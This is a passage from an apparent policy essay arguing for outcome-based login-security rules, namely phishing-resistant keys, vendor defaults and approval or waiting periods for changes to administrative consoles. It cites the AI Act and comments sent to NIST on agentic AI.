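Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the 2026 amendments mainly bought time. This is a fair criticism of a law whose technical standards are years late. It applies less to a narrow login rule, because the wholesaler would need only four security keys, which would cost $200 at an assumed $50 each.

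A better argument against writing particular technologies into law is that they can become outdated. A rule from 2018 might have named texted codes, which blocked most phishing attempts at the time, and companies could still be using them to comply. Even a modern rule that only requires "MFA" would allow app codes, which a fake site can reuse. Lawmakers can avoid this by specifying the result, as NIST does for federal staff, and requiring that a fake site be unable to reuse the login.

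Some in the industry doubt that agents need rules of their own. The Cybersecurity Coalition told NIST that agentic AI is an evolution of AI, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Cybersecurity Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*. This view supports one login rule for all powerful administrative consoles, which would have covered Stryker as well as the wholesaler. The software company Atsign argued in a comment under NIST's blog post that guidance alone won't change habits and that the safe option has to be the easiest one. That is a reason to put the duty on vendors first, since one vendor can change the default for thousands of customers.

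A law requiring two people to approve changes would be harder to write. A business with only one operator would have to recruit a second person, who might approve changes without understanding them. For such a business, the law could instead accept a waiting period with an alert to another device, which would give the operator time to cancel an intruder's edit. Any mandate should also exempt the emergency stop.
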